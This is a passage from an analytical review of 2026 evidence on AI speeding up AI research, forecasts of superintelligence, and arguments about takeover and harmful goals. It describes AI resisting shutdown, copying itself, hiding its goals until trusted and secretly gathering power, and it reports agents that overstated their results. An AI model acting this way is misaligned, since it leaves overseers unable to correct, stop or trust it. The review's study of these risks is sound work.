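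The estimate varies widely with the method. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

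dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph to test a different story. In this version, Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change of slope also fits well. The distinction matters for forecasting, because a company gets the benefit of moving to a bigger model once, whereas a steeper slope adds to the gain every month.

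### A sevenfold change at OpenAI

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and "loss" measures how badly they predict it. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 0.22 when *p* is 80%. The average loss over many tokens is the log-perplexity. OpenAI reported it for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training.

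Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In other fits, the later decline is four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

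The ratio is large partly because the earlier line is so flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little pretraining improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A LessWrong writer, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This would explain the speedup without AI doing research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in much the same way. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", but doesn't claim to know that it is right.

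If OpenAI was mostly catching up, a company whose pretraining never stalled should have a much smaller break. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the curves aren't directly comparable. Still, this is roughly what we would expect if catching up explains much of the sevenfold figure and a smaller, more general speed-up explains the rest.

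The measurement may also be unreliable, because OpenAI used a small sample and, partway through the series, changed how its models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks that is unlikely but possible.

Pretraining loss would be an incomplete guide to capability even if it were measured perfectly. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't affect the loss. In 2026, loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a change in trend at that point. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer,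 and that this can change benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes.

Capability did not start improving seven times as fast in February 2026. There is much better evidence that the pace roughly doubled, at least at Anthropic and on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

AI research agents probably contributed little to the change in 2024, since that year's agents were too weak. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and to other developments from about the same time, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, and people worked out most of these advances.

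Anthropic's change is harder to explain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", and says that other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

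Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. In its favour, it took no payment for the work beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and it was willing to contradict the company. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report for August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), published by the Associated Press. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. It also reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer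 from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These concerns don't show that the 80% figure is wrong, but outsiders can't check it.

The main rival explanation comes from a comment nostalgebraist added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong page, after METR's report came out. The industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but this was a change at OpenAI and not at Anthropic, whose scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally did. They aren't, and each company has doubled its pace only once. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI.

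This is a good explanation of how Anthropic's acceleration began, and it is consistent with METR's remark about other factors in late 2025. It is a weaker explanation of why the pace was still high a year later. METR's 80% figure is about that later period, and Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence.

An indirect check is to ask how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be for AI to have doubled the company's overall pace. Cotra (2026) works this out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but didn't work on the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted material. The researchers would have to be much more than twice as productive, for three reasons.

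Training compute and better methods both contribute to capability. Suppose each supplies half a unit of progress a year. For total progress to double to two units while compute still supplies half a unit, better methods must supply one and a half units, three times as much as before. If methods originally supplied two-thirds of the progress, they must supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

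Better methods in turn require both researchers and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple formula, the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's final estimate, which she considers very uncertain, is an uplift of about ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

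Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 12, which fits a doubling of overall progress surprisingly well, but self-reports are weak evidence. In a July 2026 research note, METR cites two earlier self-reports, an uplift of about four from Anthropic's documentation of Mythos Preview and about two from a METR study. Both came with warnings. If we run Cotra's arithmetic backwards and ignore the rising difficulty of ideas, an uplift of four makes overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of two only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Whether AI could have caused a doubling therefore depends on which self-report is most accurate.

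Records of code output are also inconclusive. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that on standard economic assumptions this implies more than a twofold uplift from coding agents alone, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

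Cotra's square-root formula also assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates do not settle whether they can. If they can't, even a tenfold uplift would not have doubled Anthropic's pace. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no compute or data bottleneck at the company, which is evidence against such a limit for now.

### What agents manage on their own

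The models in the previous section depend mostly on AI reaching the point where it no longer needs human researchers. Several direct tests indicate that it had not reached that point by late 2026.

METR's July note describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR started from a record of about 86 seconds. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour. It then gave AI agents the same problem and more than $10,000 each to spend, mostly on experiments, and looked for the budget at which people would start to achieve more per dollar than the agents.

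That budget was between $0 and $3,000. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, because they came from random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but these were small compared with everything people had spent on the problem. METR's agents worked alone, so the test doesn't measure how much a person working with an agent could achieve.

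In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested something closer to original research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. Kirgis and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

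These scores cover few tasks, and they will soon be out of date because AI companies replace their models every few months. But they are consistent with what METR heard at Anthropic, that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although researchers there described "signs of life". If AI did double Anthropic's pace, it was by helping people who still chose what to try and judged what had worked.

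OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to increase more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

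A second post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on "the jagged frontier", followed in November, covering where the agents still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports some of the figures: agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models.

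### Naam's comparison with real work

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks figures like these undermine the best-known forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI can handle inside OpenAI and Google with the length expected from benchmarks. Naam uses an 80% success threshold instead of 50%. Because METR's time horizons aren't available for every new model, he estimates them from ECI scores.

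For the same models, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal figures about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

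Reliability mostly explains the gap between the twelve-minute figure and a research intern that can do several days' work, or agents that finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. An agent can succeed at nearly half of all three-hour tasks and still fail more than a fifth of the time on half-hour tasks. A company can get a lot of use out of such an agent if failures are easy to spot, but it can't leave the agent to run a research programme.

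The larger ratios exaggerate the problem because they compare the best model from any company with what OpenAI and Google were using internally. A ratio of 33 or 41 is fairer, though its benchmark figure is still an estimate based on another estimate. An 80% standard is also harsh when applied to real work, since no system can meet it if more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible as described. Naam replies to this objection.

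Two reanalyses of METR's data help show how much of the 33-fold gap is real. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The time horizons could then be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, far too little to explain the gap. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This means that a 33-fold gap in minutes does not imply a 33-fold gap in ability, and the part of the gap below half an hour may close quickly.

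Naam seems right that we can learn little from benchmark horizons about how long a company can leave an agent unsupervised, so it is risky to use a benchmark curve to predict when human research will end. Naam's point doesn't conflict with METR's finding at Anthropic, which concerns how fast scores are rising on well-specified tasks, not how well agents do on messy ones.

### From a doubling to forecasts for 2027

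The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario of a very fast takeoff, drew much bigger conclusions from METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published their revised forecasts five days after it appeared. They start by combining METR's two central figures. If overall progress has doubled and AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. (One way to get this is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, which is 1.74.)

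This surprised them. Less than three months earlier, they had run their model of AI progress, and even with Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least that much in November 2026. Kokotajlo had previously put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" arriving before 2029. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

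They reach the 2027 date by several routes:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
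| Rerunning the full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods don't assume that automation will speed up progress further, so someone who doubts that it will can still arrive at 2027 or 2028, because the recent pace is high and the target is thought to be close. This is the most robust part of the forecast, but it still depends on whether a trend measured in benchmark scores or survey answers continues into the open-ended work where agents were doing badly.

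The February 2027 forecast is much less secure. Lifland and colleagues kept their old model and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate, which left only runs to which the model had given a very low probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such a large effect was 4%, and that an assessment like METR's would report one 80% of the time when it exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The report would raise the chance that the effect exists to 25%, but the forecast treats it as certain. If the 4% deserves no weight because it came from a bad model, the same model's surviving runs don't deserve much weight either. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusion. They also found that the forecast gets later if the model has to match an effect of 1.2 in May 2026 as well.

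Cotra reaches a similar date by assuming that the acceleration compounds, with better AI helping researchers more, so that they produce still better AI sooner. A simple extrapolation from this leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026) disputes the assumption. In September, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He wrote this before METR's report, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. His estimate and the AI Futures Project's both come from models that extrapolate well beyond a short record, and they support opposite conclusions.

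The measurements support a reasonably firm answer to only one of the three questions, the one about speed. Progress on checkable tasks at the leading companies is perhaps twice as fast as it was. METR's judgement that AI is now the main cause of the speedup at Anthropic is credible, but most of the evidence for it is secret. There is almost no public evidence on whether the gains compound. The pace doubled once at each of two companies, a year apart, which could be the start of a feedback loop or a single improvement in training spreading from one company to the other. Telling these apart would require a second rise at the same company that was not explained by a new training method or a surge of compute.

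## Whether a fast gain in capability would give control over the world

Suppose the recent doubling of pace is the start of a feedback loop, and one company reaches superintelligence within a few years. Neither the company nor its machine would control the world yet. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the best-known case that one of them soon would, and his case depends heavily on how long the takeoff lasts.

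### From a short takeoff to a single decision-maker

Besides a fast takeoff, which is over within days, Bostrom describes a moderate one that takes months or years and a slow one that takes decades or centuries. Thorstad notes that Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely. The length affects whether one project can get far ahead of its rivals. If a takeoff lasts a few days, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts, whereas over decades many projects can go through it side by side without any of them getting far ahead. A moderate takeoff could have either result.

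In Bostrom's growth equation, the size of a leader's advantage depends on how recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, changes as capability grows. Suppose a rival follows the same curve as the leader, always three months behind. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability, the rival is still close behind when the leader first doubles its capability, at about 1.5 times the starting level. But when the leader reaches a thousand times the starting level, the rival has reached only eight times. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rival is at about 890 times the starting level when the leader reaches a thousand.

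Bostrom explains what a leader could do with a large gap by listing six "cognitive superpowers": improving AI systems, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. The machine doesn't need all six at the start, because if it is superb at AI research but poor at persuasion, it can use its research ability to make itself persuasive. In his main scenario, the machine improves itself, secretly acquires computers, money and human helpers, and acts openly only when resistance would no longer work.

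*The Problem* (2025), written by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), goes further. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Power then follows almost automatically from intelligence, but only because the definition already includes it. A machine could be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and still have no factories, soldiers or legal rights.

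Bostrom's story ends with a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a world government, a dictator or a machine. A decisive strategic advantage produces a singleton only if whoever has the advantage uses it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't take over the world. Bostrom discusses this case and suggests that a machine might lack some of the restraints on governments, such as scruples, aversion to risk and the need to keep many people in agreement. That may be right, but the American monopoly was also not decisive, because the stockpile was small for most of the period and bombs alone can't occupy or govern a continent.

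### What a lead of three months is worth

Suppose a company's progress suddenly speeds up to 1.9 times its old pace, the increase METR estimated from Anthropic's benchmark scores. Its rival reaches the same position three months later and gets the same boost. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 5.7 months (3 × 1.9). Both then move equally fast, so the gap stays the same size. If the boost is tenfold, the gap is 30 months of progress at the old pace.

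GPT-5 was released 29 months after GPT-4. A country with GPT-5 probably could not have dictated terms to a world in which everyone else had GPT-4. An equally large gap in capability might matter more above human level, if it separated a system that could design a working missile shield from one that couldn't. Anyone who argues this needs to explain what the leading system could do that the others couldn't, because the size of the lead isn't enough to establish this.

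The gap becomes much larger if the rival never gets the speed-up. A leader that starts three months ahead and moves ten times as fast as its rival for a year ends up more than nine years ahead at the rival's pace. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on how quickly rivals can copy whatever caused the speed-up.

Competitors seemed to be copying the leading AI models quickly at the end of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to calculate how far models with downloadable weights lagged behind the best closed models available to the public. He found that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

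These figures don't include models that companies keep for their own use, so the leaders' real advantage over the open-weight models may be larger. But a leading company's closest competitor may well be another company that keeps its model weights private, perhaps less than three months behind. The figures also come from a period when the leaders sold access to most of their best systems, which let competitors study them. A company trying to take control of the world would probably stop selling that access.

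Even with a tenfold boost, the leader has only three calendar months before its rival has everything it has now. To turn its lead into control, the leader would have to do something in that time that the rival couldn't undo. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider what this might be when the leader is a state. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle, since no state can impose its will on another that can destroy its cities. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through.

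Rendall and colleagues also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. New weapons also have to be procured and produced. Even if an AI quickly designed a missile shield, the shield would still need thousands of interceptors. These replies make control within three months look unlikely for a state that has to build things. They are weaker grounds for dismissing the risk of war, because a state that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may strike first. Rendall and colleagues add that the leading state could lose control of its own system, which might then take the leading position itself.

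A machine acting alone has further requirements. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards, in addition to capability. They express the importance of speed as a gap,

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

where *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do and *C*<sub>control</sub> for people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, *G* widens. They treat this as shorthand, since neither quantity has an agreed measure, and they warn that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed. The safeguards may have had plenty of margin to begin with, and a gap that never changes may already be dangerous. Learning that capability is growing twice as fast as before therefore tells us little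 about control unless we also know how fast the safeguards are improving.

### Whether intelligence is one thing, and whether it brings power

The argument so far assumes that a machine can be far more intelligent than people in general. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, disputes this. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers debates a spectator sport, but he set out his arguments and invited a reply. Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker responded in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

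**Intelligence as a quantity.** Pinker says that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, and extrapolate from animals to dull people, then to clever people, and finally to a machine that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI Feb 2023*, he called the idea of a general superintelligence "incoherent" and said that being able to picture Superman's powers doesn't make them physically possible either.

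Alexander replies that he needs only the ordinary meaning of "intelligent". He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this just below human level. He also points out that when the two argued in 2022, Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't get past GPT-3's failures at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 did.

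Alexander's other evidence is that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Across generations of AI models, those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

Alexander has the stronger argument on this point. "More intelligent" is a meaningful description, and Pinker's guesses about where progress would stop have held up poorly. But a correlation between test scores doesn't show that high scorers end up in charge. Alexander ranks chimpanzees as smarter than mice, yet there are vastly more mice. People dominate both species through tools, inherited knowledge and large-scale cooperation, which no individual human brain could supply.

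Pinker's view that AI will have uneven abilities is also less reassuring than he suggests. Bostrom's superpowers are separate skills, and a machine might need only one or two of them to gain control. A machine that was brilliant at breaking into computers could still be dangerous if it were hopeless at running a household.

The other half of Pinker's argument is stronger. He says that every intelligent system is limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only by observation and experiment. Alexander mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Unlike a mathematical proof, a new weapon or drug requires trials, and in Luuk's simulations, slow tests removed most of the speed advantage gained by choosing hypotheses well.

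A machine would start with the published results of centuries of human experiments, though, and it could combine them in ways that no single person has time for. How much more experimenting it would need depends on the superpower. Someone testing an attack on software can run it against a copy and see the result in seconds. Testing a method of persuasion requires people to try it on, which an AI company with many users already has. Testing an interceptor or a new chip process requires factories and months of waiting. Pinker's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden leap in physical technology, but it gives little reason to doubt one in hacking.

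Later in the exchange, Pinker and Alexander discussed machines' dependence on people. Robbins (2026) summarizes their disagreement in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in which Rand judges both men. Pinker sees the machines' reliance on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over power willingly. Pinker is right about an immediate massacre, because a machine that killed everyone tomorrow would soon run out of electricity. But machines could depend on people and still control them, just as kings ruled the farmers who fed them.

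Alexander's expectation also fits the scenario he helped to write. In the ending of "AI 2027" that Pinker quotes, the AI waits until it looks as if people have succeeded in aligning it with human goals. It then oversees cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and turns on people only after it has spread factories and solar panels over the prairies and icecaps. People willingly give it much of its power because it has been useful. A scenario like this depends more on the AI being patient and hiding its goals well than on a fast takeoff.

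**Six conditions for extinction.** *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), 网易's edited Chinese translation of Pinker's November essay, also lists six conditions that would have to be met before AI could cause human extinction. Somebody must build a truly superhuman AI; it must adopt the goal of killing everyone; it must hide this goal and escape control; it must obtain the physical means; it must overcome resistance from governments, armies, other AI systems and billions of people; and it must carry out the plan perfectly. For all six to have a 30% probability of being met, which is about what Alexander has estimated for extinction, each would need a probability of about 82%.

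The arithmetic is correct, but the links don't have to be equally likely. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the combined chance is also about 30%. The later links become more likely if the first one holds, because a machine that can outthink its makers can more easily hide things from them and get resources. Requiring perfect execution also seems too strict, since conquerors have often won after making serious mistakes. Pinker's fifth condition matters most for the question of power, because if other systems are only a few months behind, some of them will be used for defence.

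### How quickly capability turns into effects

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides a common view in AI safety into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. Critics of an intelligence explosion mostly dispute the first two. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against the third in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

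The invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption by people and organisations each happen at their own pace, and adoption is usually the slowest. When factories switched from steam to electricity, replacing the steam engine with an electric motor achieved little. The gains came after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took about forty years.

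Organisations are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in development, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system authority over important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.

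Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, but technology has greatly increased human power, and people will have AI tools as well. On this view, we should compare an AI with people who are using AI, who are much harder to outperform than people without it. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, two of Bostrom's superpowers, strategic planning and social manipulation, would be hard for an AI to acquire.

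Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go as evidence for a rapid passage through human level. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor think games are a misleading guide. A Go program can play itself millions of times under fixed rules, with a clear result at the end of each game, but a program that runs a supply chain or a military campaign can't practise that way.

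Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now describe AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They still argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Since they accept much of what their opponents say about the speed of progress, the disagreement is now mostly about what happens after a system is built.

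One reply is that software can spread faster than electric motors did. Somebody had to manufacture and install every motor, but a company can copy a model onto thousands of machines in hours. A business that has spent three years fitting AI into its work can switch to the next model by changing a setting, so it does most of the work of adoption only once. Rendall and colleagues point out that copying could also make AI systems far more numerous than people. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly answer that an upgrade doesn't automatically give a model more authority. A bank can install a better model and keep the old limit on how much money the model may move.

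A more serious reply is that an attacker can use AI against people who haven't adopted it. Payments, electricity grids, communications and many weapons now run on software, and a hospital that refuses to buy AI can still lose its records to an attack that AI carried out. Slow adoption limits what people gain from AI much more than it limits what an intruder can take, so *AI as Normal Technology* has a real gap as an argument about power.

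Someone who breaks into a payment network and shuts it down causes chaos, but nobody has to obey them afterwards. To get lasting control from an attack, they would need to threaten something worse, keep the threat credible while engineers repaired the damage, and prevent retaliation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It would help most against this kind of threat, because a country that can run its hospitals and power stations by hand for a month is much harder to blackmail.

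Competition could also weaken the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. If one bank lets its AI approve loans in seconds while another has a committee review each one, the second bank will be under pressure to drop the committee. Armies face the same pressure with higher stakes. Institutions set the pace only while the people running them are willing to be slower than their rivals, and rapid progress makes that more expensive. No single machine or company needs a decisive lead for control to slip away in this manner. (Gradual loss of control and seizures of power by people raise separate questions, which belong with the discussion of harm without a sudden gain.)

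### Fast without being sudden

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a takeoff need not be abrupt to be fast, contrary to a common assumption. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown. At a more familiar 3%, doubling takes about 23 years.

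Christiano expected a gradual takeoff because a slightly worse version of a machine usually comes first. Before there is an AI that can transform the economy, there will be one that can do almost as much, and people will already be using it to make money and speed up research. Some writers object that human intelligence appeared abruptly, since chimpanzees have similar brains and no technology. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology, so progress could look like a jump once selection began to favour related abilities. AI companies have been working directly on useful abilities, which leaves fewer easy gains to discover suddenly.

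In this world, Christiano thought, a year's lead might still give someone a decisive strategic advantage. But everyone would be moving so fast that getting a year ahead would be about as hard as having aeroplanes thirty years before anyone else.

In the earlier example, the rival stayed three months behind on the calendar, so a tenfold boost stretched the gap to 2.5 years of former progress. If the boost instead comes from tools that both companies can buy, the rival is still three months of former progress behind, but at ten times the pace it covers that distance in about nine days. The effect of acceleration on a lead therefore depends on whether the leader keeps its best systems to itself. Companies already do this to some extent, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from an internal model. Outsiders can't tell how much of the companies' progress comes from the models they hold back.

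If takeoff is gradual in Christiano's sense, governments would probably see it coming, since economic growth of 19% a year is hard to miss. They would have only a few years to react, whereas factories needed forty to adapt to electric motors.

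## Whether very capable systems would have harmful goals

How much a few years' warning would matter depends on what goals the machines would have. An overwhelmingly powerful machine would not be a catastrophe if its goal were for people to flourish, so the survival argument needs its third step, that very capable systems would have harmful goals by default. The case for this step rests on two general claims about goals and one about how companies train AI.

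### The two general claims

Bostrom (2012) gave both general claims their current wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence and final goals can vary independently "in principle". By "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also compatible with moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being, because an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

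In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He expected advanced systems to have "drives", including ones to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took care to counteract them. Bostrom later thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. For example, few people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing them helps with most of what they want.

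Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

In an invented example, a library gives an AI system the sole goal of completing a catalogue of the library's photographs by the end of the year. A complete catalogue is worth 1 to the system and an incomplete one is worth 0, so it ranks plans by their chance of success. There is a 10% chance that the staff will switch it off early to save money. If they don't, there is a 5% chance that a hardware fault will stop it, or 1% if it copies itself onto the library's other computers.

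| Plan | Chance of a complete catalogue |
|---|---|
| Work as told | 85.5% |
| Disable the off switch | 95% |
| Disable the off switch and make copies | 99% |

The system chooses the third plan, although it has no fear of death and no interest in computers. A more modest goal might not help. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using more resources to check that there really are 32, and if it values nothing else, it never has a reason to stop.

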